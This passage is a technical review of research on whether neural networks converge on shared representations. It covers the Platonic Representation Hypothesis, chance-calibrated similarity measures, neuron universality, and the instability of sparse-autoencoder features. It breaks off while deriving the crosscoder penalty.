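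Putnam's "same liquid" relation similarly leaves open which physical properties are important, and the answer depends on our interests. Likewise, two researchers can agree on all the facts but give opposite answers about the stretched square because one cares about what a later layer could recover from it and the other cares about distances. Fodor and Lepore made much the same point when they said that things are similar only in some respect.

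But Yao and colleagues require the group to include every transformation that the architecture allows without changing the function the model computes. For example, an attention layer, which passes information between tokens, compares a "query" vector from one token with "key" vectors from others by taking dot products. In ordinary attention, applying any invertible matrix to all the queries and a compensating matrix to all the keys leaves every dot product the same, but it may completely change the angle between two keys. A claim about that angle is therefore not a claim about the function the model computes.

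Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a particular set of trained weights are facts about the model that a company actually has, but they say that anyone who wants to generalise from such a fact must show that it is stable across training runs. This resembles Putnam's reliance on normal samples, where one odd glass of liquid doesn't determine what water is.

Putnam could say that when we ask whether two samples are the same liquid, we are usually interested in their composition, because it explains much of how a liquid behaves. For neural networks, no group of transformations is an equally natural standard for counting two representations as the same. Allowing affine transformations makes sense if we want to know what the next layer could recover, while allowing only similarity transformations makes sense if we want to know which inputs a model places close together. Two models can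 therefore have the same concept of water in one of these senses and different concepts in the other.

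## Whether models converge on one representation as they improve

If models became more alike as they improved, that might mean that there is one best way to represent the world, and that capable models share a concept of water because there is only one good concept of water to have. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make roughly this claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They hold that neural networks with different training objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects on a wall. In the analogy, the shadows are training data and the objects are the reality that, according to the hypothesis, models represent increasingly well.

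The idea that models converge on one representation as they improve combines three claims: models resemble one another, they resemble one another more as they become more capable, and they do so because they track the same reality. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the other two, and most of the evidence bears on only one of them.

### The evidence from 2024

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. They counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each model could solve, and measured neighbour overlap using the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations. However, 49 of the 78 models were the same small network trained on different images, many of them synthetic. Some of the weaker models may have had less similar representations because they had never seen ordinary photographs.

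The second experiment compared vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models, and checked whether an image and its caption had the same ten nearest neighbours. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models included DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and reported the highest score.

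Language models that were better at predicting text had more neighbours in common with the vision models. But the scores reached only 0.16 out of 1, so an image and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten neighbours on average. This is still well above chance, since unrelated models would share about 0.1 of a neighbour. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference between the models.

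"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first used CKA to compare models and found only a very weak trend towards alignment, even among models of the same modality. It then switched to comparing nearest neighbours, partly because it may not matter exactly how far a model places an orange from Bill Gates. That is a sensible reason, but it means that the paper's evidence for a shared model of reality is mainly evidence about which items models place close together.

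### Why better models might become more alike

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence:

- **Task generality.** Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. A model that only has to tell lakes from deserts can rely on colour, but one that must also predict ice and floods has fewer options.
- **Capacity.** If some representation is the best one for a training objective, larger models are more likely to get close to it.
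- **Simplicity bias.** Deep networks tend to find simple solutions that fit their data, and larger networks may do so more strongly. Without this tendency, a large model could end up with an elaborate solution of its own.

Training on more tasks doesn't obviously lead models to a single geometry, because a later layer can undo a stretch, so a stretched representation can pass all the same tasks. Shi and colleagues studied this in a linear autoencoder, a simple network that encodes its input and then reconstructs it. They prove that, under an idealised form of gradient descent, two runs keep differences that come from their random starting weights, however much data they receive. In their experiment, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size met the set standard for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA. With a penalty on large weights, the runs agreed reliably from 4,096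 training examples upwards. In this toy model, more data makes the runs agree only if something else, such as that penalty, selects among the equally good solutions.

Huh and colleagues also describe what the shared representation could be. Imagine that the world is a sequence of events z, that a camera turns each event into an image x, and that a writer turns it into a text y. A contrastive learner is a model that learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. Under mild conditions, the best representation f for such a learner satisfies

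⟨f(xₐ), f(x_b)⟩ = log [P(xₐ, x_b) / (P(xₐ) P(x_b))] + constant

where P(xₐ, x_b) is the probability that the two observations occur close together. If boats appear near rivers eight times as often as chance would predict, the inner product for "boat" and "river" is log 8 plus the constant.

Suppose the camera and the writer both give every event its own distinct observation. Then P(xₐ, x_b) = P(yₐ, y_b) = P(zₐ, z_b), so a vision model and a language model would have the same kernel up to a constant, and that kernel would describe which events tend to occur together in the world. To check this on real data, Huh and colleagues worked out a layout of colours from how often colours occur near each other in images. It roughly matched the layout that language models learn from text, and both resembled how people perceive colours.

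The proof by Huh and colleagues assumes that different things produce different observations. This excludes Putnam's Twin Earth, where two different liquids produced the same observations in 1750, so even a perfect learner would have found out nothing about the difference. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly covers only one-to-one observations, and that a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also found that more detailed captions raised the agreement between language and vision models, as expected if missing information limits convergence.

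*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises the more basic objection that representations can't converge to a statistical model of reality, in the sense that Huh and colleagues intend, because such a model is not itself a representation. This problem may be fixable using the mathematical version, in which representations converge to a common kernel that encodes statistics of the world.

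### Correcting scores for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why large models can score higher than small ones on measures of representational similarity, even when the large models' representations have nothing in common.

One is **width**, the number of neurons in a layer. Suppose that two models have d₁ and d₂ neurons, and that their activations on *n* inputs are independent random numbers with a variance of 1. Each neuron in one model still has a small accidental covariance with each neuron in the other. CKA adds up the squares of these covariances, and their expected sum is

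d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

which grows with width. This is why two models full of noise can have a high CKA, about 0.89 at eight neurons per input, the highest ratio in this debate. Real activations vary in fewer independent directions, so their chance level is lower, but it can still rise as models get wider. For neighbour overlap, the chance level is k / (n − 1), or about 0.01 here, whatever the width.

The other reason is **depth**. Reporting the highest-scoring pair of layers favours deep models because they have more pairs to compare. A 12-layer model forms 288 pairs with a 24-layer model and 960 with an 80-layer model, and the highest of 960 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 288.

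Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects as follows:

1. Compute the score in the usual way, with each image paired with its own caption, and take the highest value over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, using the same shuffle in every layer, and take the highest value again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times (they used 200 in their synthetic tests) to find the range of scores that chance produces for these two models.
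4. Find the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the chance scores exceed.
5. Report max(0, (observed − τ) / (1 − τ)).

The shuffle breaks the connection between the two models' inputs without changing either model. Suppose a pair of small models has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40, while a pair of large models has a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.55. The raw scores rise with size, but the calibrated scores fall from 0.17 to 0.11.

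Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of vision and language models with 204 pairs of models, using captioned images from the same source. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

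A version of CKA that responds only to small distances showed no alignment after calibration. So as models become more capable, they become more similar in which inputs they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place those neighbours. Video models showed the same contrast between CKA and neighbour overlap as image models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the **Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis**, which says that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, which implies it. If they are right, more capable models are more consistent in placing a caption about a lake next to one about a river, but still differ in how far they place both from a caption about a desert.

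### Whether calibration removed a real trend

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that the calibration itself may have removed the global trend. When the inputs are shuffled, the expected CKA for one pair of layers is

√(r₁r₂) / (n − 1)

where r₁ and r₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions in which the two layers' activations vary. Some layers have far more effective dimensions than others, and the threshold for the highest score turns out to lie near the largest chance level of any pair of layers. But the layers with the largest chance level need not be the ones that match best. A large model with one very high-dimensional layer can therefore face a high threshold even if its best match is elsewhere.

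They tested this on four families of language models. The trend in the table is the rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA with vision models. A trend of 1 means every larger model scored higher.

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

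Calibration removed most of the trend, or reversed it, in the three families where the chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In the fourth family, Pythia, the raw score grew faster than the chance level, and the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues compared only the middle layers or only the last layers, the calibrated trend had the same direction as before in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

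That seems right, but these results don't establish global convergence. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have only three sizes each, too few for a trend to reach statistical significance. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before comparing models. After subtracting the average chance score, the trends at the middle layers of BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap with clipping, and −1.00 and −0.92 without it. So even the trend in neighbour overlap, which both sides regard as more secure, can depend on how researchers treat a few extreme activations.

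Shi and colleagues explain the wider dispute with their **Lattice Representation Hypothesis**. It builds on their ordering of criteria for agreement from stronger to weaker, and holds that the full set of criteria two models meet describes what they share. The Platonic hypothesis implies agreement on all distances, one of the strongest criteria, but the evidence for it is agreement on neighbours, one of the weakest. The lattice hypothesis also holds that the training procedure and objective help determine which criteria separately trained models reliably meet.

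Their theory includes a case in which models order all distances the same way but differ in the distances themselves. Given enough data, two contrastive learners with different objectives can learn the same relation but stretch it differently. Models could then share a global order and still have a low CKA. But real vision and language models don't seem to fit this case. When Shi and colleagues tried to convert one model's distances into the other's, allowing any order-preserving function explained almost nothing more than a straight line did. The models differ in which things they place further apart, not only in the scale of the distances.

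### How much agreement there is on neighbours

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them, so they changed two things at once. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separated the two in September 2026. As a global measure that ignores distances, they used the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees (the shortest sets of links joining all the inputs) have in common. They also made stricter versions of this measure and of neighbour overlap, in which a shared link counts for less if its length differs between the models:

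weight = exp(−|log(length in A / length in B)| / τ)

Here τ sets how strict the comparison is. At τ = 0.1, a link that is 10 per cent longer in one model has a weight of 0.39, and at τ = 0.01 its weight is almost zero.

All 204 pairs of models shared more tree links than chance would predict, and the overlap generally rose with capability. When You and colleagues also required lengths to match at τ = 0.1, neighbour overlap kept 39 per cent of its calibrated value and tree overlap kept 35 per cent. At τ = 0.01, both kept less than 6 per cent. A stricter rule was bound to reduce the overlap, but the rise with capability also flattened. You and colleagues conclude that the main contrast is between relations and distances, and that models converge on relations at both local and global scales.

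Overlap between minimum spanning trees is weaker evidence of shared global relations than it appears, because every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 per cent of the tree links that vision and language models shared, so tree overlap mostly reflects nearest-neighbour overlap. The other shared links were more numerous than expected by chance in over 90 per cent of model pairs, but no trend with model size was established.

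Tests on larger collections of inputs show that the agreement is coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) compared nearest neighbours in DINOv2 and an OpenLLaMA model, using collections of up to 15 million captioned images. In its examples, each model's nearest neighbour becomes a better match as the collection grows, but the two models no longer share the same one. Shi and colleagues found a similar fall at a smaller scale, with the median overlap between vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours dropping from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384.

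They attribute at least part of this fall to the finer scale of the comparison. The chance level also fell, from about 0.039 to 0.0006, so agreement rose relative to chance, from roughly twice to fourteen times that level. Plausibly, both models group pictures of lakes together but differ in which of a thousand lakes they place closest to a given one. Finer agreement is possible, since the overlap between language models that differed only in their random seed hardly changed as the collection grew.

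Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of why neighbours might match when distances don't. They model a representation as

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + noise

Here Z is a list of zeros and ones that shows which attributes the input X has, and M gives each attribute's weight in a particular model. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and A gives each attribute a direction in that model's activation space. "Lake" and "river" share many attributes, so they lie close together in any model with little noise. Two models can still weight the attributes differently, which changes the larger distances. In support of this account, Bangachev and colleagues found that features they extracted with sparse autoencoders often agreed better between vision and language models than the original activations did.

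### Why untrained models can look more alike

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 800 questions, 200 each on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and recorded activations at the last token of each question. For the 14 smaller models, they also compared versions with random, untrained weights. The untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, while the trained models had an average of 0.612.

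The use of CKA may partly explain why untrained models scored as more alike than trained ones. Its chance level is high with 800 inputs and thousands of neurons, and Usama and Chang didn't calibrate their scores. But neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435), and chance would give less than 0.01, so the untrained models do have something in common.

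Untrained networks still tend to turn similar inputs into similar activations, so two questions that share many words can lie close together in two networks that have learned nothing. Shuffling doesn't correct for this similarity, because it destroys the similarity along with everything else that depends on the inputs. A score that remains after calibration shows that two models respond to the same inputs in related ways, but not that training made them do so. To show that training did, researchers also need to compare the score with one from untrained networks of the same design.

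Usama and Chang infer that training drives models apart from a similar starting point. This is uncertain because they don't say which layers the figure of 0.612 covers, and their scores for trained models depend heavily on the layer. In the middle layers, trained models reach 0.944, above the average for untrained ones. Even if training does drive models apart at first, more capable trained models could still be more alike than less capable ones, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts. The original study can't settle how training changes similarity, because only one of its 78 vision models was untrained.

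Usama and Chang also split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. A probe trained on one model predicted whether another would be correct 66 per cent of the time, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 per cent of the time. Removing the directions that the probes relied on changed between 1.5 and 5.5 per cent of answers, depending on the test. These models seem to be more alike in how they encode a question than in how they produce an answer.

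### Reality or shared data

Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science converges on the truth, and cite Putnam among its sources. Scientists may agree because they are right, or because they read the same textbooks. Language models may likewise converge because they learn from overlapping text, with similar architectures and the same basic task. Usama and Chang cite Zeyu Li and colleagues for the claim that overlap in data and tasks makes models more similar. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that researchers often aim for human-like performance, and that the available hardware favours certain designs.

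The agreement between vision and language models is the best evidence that shared training data is not the whole explanation for convergence. A model such as DINOv2 is trained without text, so it can't have learned which things to represent as similar from the documents used to train a language model. Similar architecture is not a promising explanation either, because nothing in an untrained network connects the pixels of a lake with the word "lake". The agreement most likely comes from something that images and captions have in common.

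That common source could be the world or people's interests. People decide what to photograph and write about, and both kinds of model might represent boats as close to rivers because people like pictures and stories of boats on rivers. The difference matters for whether the shared concept of water is a concept of a natural kind. The scores can't distinguish the two explanations, since both predict the same neighbours.

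A finding about word frequency is similarly ambiguous. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models (models that turn a text into a single vector) agree more about common English words than about rare ones. Their results suggest that the noise in a word's representation shrinks with the square root of the word's frequency, as sampling error does. More examples would produce this pattern whether the models were estimating facts about the world or how people use words.

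Huh and colleagues review studies in which neural network activations resemble brain recordings, and suggest that brains and models face similar tasks and data. This comparison may not be fully independent, because although people don't learn to see from the web, they wrote the text and chose the photographs that models are trained on. One of the studies Huh and colleagues cite, by Conwell and colleagues, found that a model's training data has a large effect on how closely it resembles the brain. Gröger and colleagues add that the choice of similarity measure can change which models look most like the brain.

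World models, which predict how an environment will change, may allow a cleaner test, because researchers can know the true state of a simulated environment and compare it with the model's representation. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence of convergence in models that learn the same visual environment, with limits that depend on their architecture. Agreement between such models is not enough on its own, so researchers would also need the task-based analysis that Landau and Keren recommend.

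Usama and Chang found that, overall, models' representations were more alike on questions that most models got wrong than on questions that most got right. CKA was 0.897 on questions that at most four of the 14 models answered correctly, and 0.830 on questions that at least ten answered correctly. Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on the hard questions and 0.89 on the easy ones, perhaps because few methods lead to a correct answer. For common sense, the gap was negligible. If models become alike by tracking reality, as the Platonic hypothesis holds, one might expect them to be most alike where they succeed. The overall result is therefore evidence against the hypothesis, but it is weak evidence because a model can represent a question accurately without knowing the answer.

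The questions about popular misconceptions are more informative, because much of what people write on these topics is false. If models converge on what people write, they could be very similar on the questions they get wrong. In this domain, Usama and Chang found that CKA was 0.084 higher on the questions that most models failed than on those that most answered correctly. But the domain has only 200 questions, so few that an uncorrected CKA could differ between the two groups simply because one was smaller.

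## Matching single features between models

We can't tell from a high similarity score for two whole representations which part of one model corresponds to which part of the other. Two models can have a CKA of 1 even if no neuron in either has a counterpart in the other. A researcher who has found a deception feature in one model and wants to find the same feature in another needs a match between single features. Researchers first looked for such matches among neurons.

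### Neurons in four image classifiers

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks of the same design to classify the same photographs, starting each from different random weights. All four reached nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. Li and colleagues then ran a separate set of photographs through the networks and calculated the correlation between each neuron in one network and each neuron in the same layer of another:

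ρ(i, j) = E[(Xᵢ − μᵢ)(Yⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ)

Here Xᵢ and Yⱼ are the two neurons' activations on the same photograph, E is the average over photographs, and μ and σ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation. A value near 1 means the two neurons' activations rise and fall together, whatever their scale.

One way to pair neurons across two networks is to match each neuron in the first with the most highly correlated neuron in the second, even if several share a partner. Another is to require one-to-one pairs and choose the assignment with the highest total correlation. Li and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on most of the well-matched neurons, but where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. They suggest that one network might use six neurons to represent faces where another uses five, so one-to-one matching would leave the sixth neuron with an almost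 unrelated partner.

| Layer | Neurons with no counterpart above a correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

A neuron that matches no single neuron in another network may still correspond to a small group of them. Li and colleagues predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. On average, about five neurons were enough in the first layer and two or three in the second. In the later layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and they didn't fully understand why. They concluded that the networks learn common subspaces but divide them along different axes.

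*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) gives a theory of matches between groups of neurons in two networks. It breaks every match into "simple" matches, which can't be divided further. The networks are alike neuron by neuron if many simple matches pair one neuron with one neuron, and they differ at least in detail if all simple matches involve large groups.

### The universality claim

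In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made recurring features a central idea in interpretability. They proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", which is the **universality hypothesis**. If the hypothesis is true in its strongest form, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features to consult when studying new models. If it is mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one at a time.

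Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four different kinds of vision model. They also found high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of a boundary and smooth colour on the other. But they called their evidence for universality "anecdotal", and they didn't think correlations between neurons could settle the question. A neuron that detects the texture of fur and a neuron that detects dogs' bodies might be highly correlated even though they detect different things.

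"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" proposes a stricter test, in which researchers first work out what several features detect, then show that those features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many models. To show that the circuits match too, they would need to find the same pattern of weights between corresponding features in each model.

Olah and colleagues had already done much of this test for curve detectors in one network. They generated images that activated the neurons as strongly as possible, and the images contained curves. They drew artificial curves at different angles and checked that each neuron responded only near its own angle. They also worked out from the weights how the network could detect curves, then set the weights of a new circuit by hand to use the same method, and the new circuit behaved much like the original. These experiments give far better evidence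 than a correlation, but they take too long to repeat for every feature in every model.

### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied the quicker approach to language models on a large scale. They used five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. They ran 100 million tokens through all five, and for each neuron in the first model they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four.

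With 98,304 neurons to choose from, the best match may look good even if neurons are not meaningful units. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also looked for the best match after randomly rotating each layer of the other models, and subtracted that correlation:

excess(i) = average over the other models of [max ρ(i, j) − max ρ(i, j after rotation)]

where each maximum is over the neurons *j* of the other model. Only 1,253 neurons, or about 1.3 per cent, had an excess above 0.5. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle dictates a threshold of 0.5. But they had chosen favourable conditions, since models with different designs or training data would probably have even fewer neurons in common.

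The neurons that do recur are usually easy to interpret. Some activate when the previous token contains a comma, and others activate in medical texts. Eighteen of the 26 letters of the alphabet each have a neuron that activates most strongly on that letter and less strongly on tokens that begin with it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that over 80 per cent of such neurons were still universal at later stages. Disabling them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

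Some types of neurons are distributed similarly across the layers of all five models, even though few individual neurons match. Neurons that raise the probability of a related group of tokens become more common after the halfway point of each model. Near the last layer, neurons that lower the probability of such a group outnumber them.

The low share of matching neurons may mean that the models learned different things, or that they learned similar things that single neurons don't capture. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Another network might recognise all three without having a neuron that responds to just this combination. Gurnee and colleagues take their result as further evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a network does.

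### How sparse autoencoders find features

A sparse autoencoder is supposed to find better units. It has a **dictionary** of directions in activation space, usually many more than the space has dimensions, and it rewrites each pattern of activations as a sum of a few of them. Let h be the model's activations at some layer and let e₁, …, e_F be the directions in the dictionary. The autoencoder computes

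z = σ(W h + b)

ĥ = z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + … + z_F e_F + c

Here W, b and c are learned, and σ is a function that keeps the coefficients z from being negative and helps to make most of them zero. The coefficient zᵢ says how active feature *i* is. Training adjusts the whole autoencoder to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + α · penalty(z)

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. The usual penalty, L1, is the sum of the coefficients. An alternative called TopK drops the penalty, keeps the *k* largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. For example, GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per token in its main channel, which a TopK autoencoder might describe with a dictionary of 16,384 features, 64 of which are active at a time.

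Researchers have found that many of these features respond to a single recognisable property, such as a topic or a part of speech. But training selects a dictionary for reproducing the activations accurately with few features at a time. It doesn't require the features to be meaningful or the model to use them, and many dictionaries might reproduce the activations about equally well under the same limit.

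### Comparing the dictionaries of different models

Since the axes of two models' activation spaces don't correspond, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, started from when each feature is active:

1. Run the same text through both models and record how active every feature is at every token.
2. Pair each feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other whose activity correlates with it most.
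3. Remove pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose top five tokens have no keyword in common, and pairs in which several features have the same partner.
4. Compare the arrangement of the remaining directions in the two models with SVCCA and RSA.
5. Repeat the comparison with random pairings to find the scores that chance would produce.

SVCCA and RSA normally compare how two models arrange a set of inputs, but here they compare how two dictionaries arrange a set of features. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 for random pairings.

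Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features that respond to related words. Between two small Pythia models, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83, against 0.15 when they shuffled the pairs within the group. Features for countries scored 0.72, against 0.14. Between two Gemma models, however, features for countries scored 0.39, against 0.17, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

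Lan and colleagues set out to test whether parts of the dictionaries have a similar structure. These results show that they do, but not how much of the dictionaries match. Typically only about 20 per cent of the pairs remained after filtering, and in a comparison of two Llama models only 7 per cent did. Removing the pairs that responded to punctuation and the like raised the scores significantly. The gap between SVCCA and RSA also suggests that the distances between features match much less closely than their main directions of variation. And because the method pairs activity token by token, Lan and colleagues compared only models that divide text into tokens in the same way, most of them closely related.

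They also found that features can match individually without matching as a group. A set of feature pairs with a fairly high average correlation, such as 0.6, could have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03. Such features are active on much the same tokens in both models but are arranged differently relative to each other. If having the same concept means having the same relations to other concepts, correlated activity is not enough to show that two models share a concept.

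### Two dictionaries for one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether the method finds the same features when run twice on the same model. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed.

Because both dictionaries describe the same activation space, Paulo and Belrose could compare directions by their cosine similarity. They matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the directions the autoencoder uses to detect features (the rows of W) and once on the directions it adds together (the e's). They counted a feature as shared if both assignments gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity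 of at least 0.7 each time.

Only 42 per cent of the features were shared between dictionaries trained for a Pythia layer. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted the feature's activity well in an automated test. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only that other autoencoder might have concluded that the model had no feature for these abbreviations.

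Some dictionaries are more consistent than this, so no single figure describes how unstable sparse autoencoders are. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its results were robust to the random seed. Paulo and Belrose mention earlier studies of GPT-2 in which over 90 per cent of features were shared, though those studies used smaller dictionaries and a different activation function. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with L1 penalties than with TopK, more after longer training, and less in larger dictionaries.

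### Why the dictionaries differ

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. They estimated how reliably each feature reappears:

p̂ᵢ = (number of other dictionaries with a direction whose cosine with eᵢ is at least 0.7) / 95

The average was about 0.75. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the model and dictionary size were different, and the criterion was looser because it compared only the e's. Many features reappeared in nearly every dictionary, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

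Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable features, which reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, with unstable features, which reappeared in at most 5 per cent. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because the unstable ones were active less than half as often. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to the surface form of the text. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of unstable features and 11 per cent of stable ones.

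The individual directions of the unstable features changed from one dictionary to the next, but the subspace they spanned was largely the same, so they are probably not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders often find the same region of activation space and divide it up differently, much as Li and colleagues found for neurons.

Suppose, for example, that part of a model's activity lies evenly around a circle. One dictionary has directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each can reproduce any point on the circle by adding positive amounts of at most two directions. Rotating the circle leaves it unchanged, so the two dictionaries are equally accurate and equally sparse, and training favors neither. But the closest directions from the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5. By the 0.7 criterion,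 the dictionaries have no features in common, although they describe the same plane.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise argues that similar behaviour in two dictionaries doesn't guarantee that they contain the same features.

### What a mismatch between two models can show

If a method finds different features when it is run twice on the same model, we can't attribute every mismatch between two models to the models themselves. Suppose that two dictionaries for model A share 42 per cent of their features, and that a dictionary for A shares 35 per cent with a dictionary for model B by the same criterion. Of the 65 per cent that have no counterpart in B's dictionary, we would expect 58 even if B were an exact copy of A, so only the drop from 42 to 35 per cent is evidence of a difference between the models.

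Lan and colleagues trained two autoencoders with different seeds on each layer of Pythia-70m and compared each pair using their own method. The pairs scored 0.376 on average, whereas an autoencoder compared with itself scores 1. They had trained these autoencoders on far less text than the ones in their main comparisons, so better autoencoders would probably agree more. But with autoencoders of this quality, a score of 0.376 between two different models would be no evidence that the models differ.

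The method can also produce false matches. Paulo and Belrose learned that the developers of a widely used collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2 had started all of them from the same seed. They think this probably helped another team match features between neighbouring layers. Lan and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights also yield interpretable features, so even an interpretable feature may not be something the network learned.

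To check whether their matches reflected training, Lan and colleagues compared features from a trained Pythia model with features from a randomised copy. The scores were very low, and only about 1 per cent of the pairs survived the filters. This is some evidence that their other matches reflect training, but it is weaker than it looks, because the autoencoders they trained themselves kept only 2 to 4 per cent of pairs even when the models weren't randomised. They also didn't compare two random networks with each other, although Usama and Chang found that untrained networks can look very alike.

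A better method is to train several autoencoders for each model and compare only the features that reappear reliably. If a feature appears in 95 of 96 autoencoders for model A and in none of 96 for model B, chance in training the autoencoders is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The models may differ in whether they have the feature, or at least in how strongly and in which layer they represent it.

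### One dictionary for several models

Instead of training separate dictionaries and matching them afterwards, researchers can train one dictionary for both models. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, the **crosscoder**, in 2024. It computes one set of coefficients z from both models' activations for the same input, and has two directions for each feature, eᵢᴬ in model A and eᵢᴮ in model B. Leaving out constant terms,

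ĥ_A = Σᵢ zᵢeᵢᴬ and ĥ_B = Σᵢ zᵢeᵢᴮ

In the basic version, training minimises

‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(‖eᵢᴬ‖ + ‖eᵢᴮ‖)

The lengths of a feature's two directions show whether it belongs to one model or both. If both directions are long, the feature helps to reproduce both models' activations and counts as shared. If the length of eᵢᴮ is close to zero, the feature counts as specific to A.

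The penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model. Suppose that both models represent a concept, but A represents it strongly, with a length of 1, and B weakly, with a length of 0.15. Fix the coefficient at 1 whenever the concept is present. If a model's true length is *b* and the crosscoder gives it a length of *v*, the cost for that model is

(b − v)² + λv

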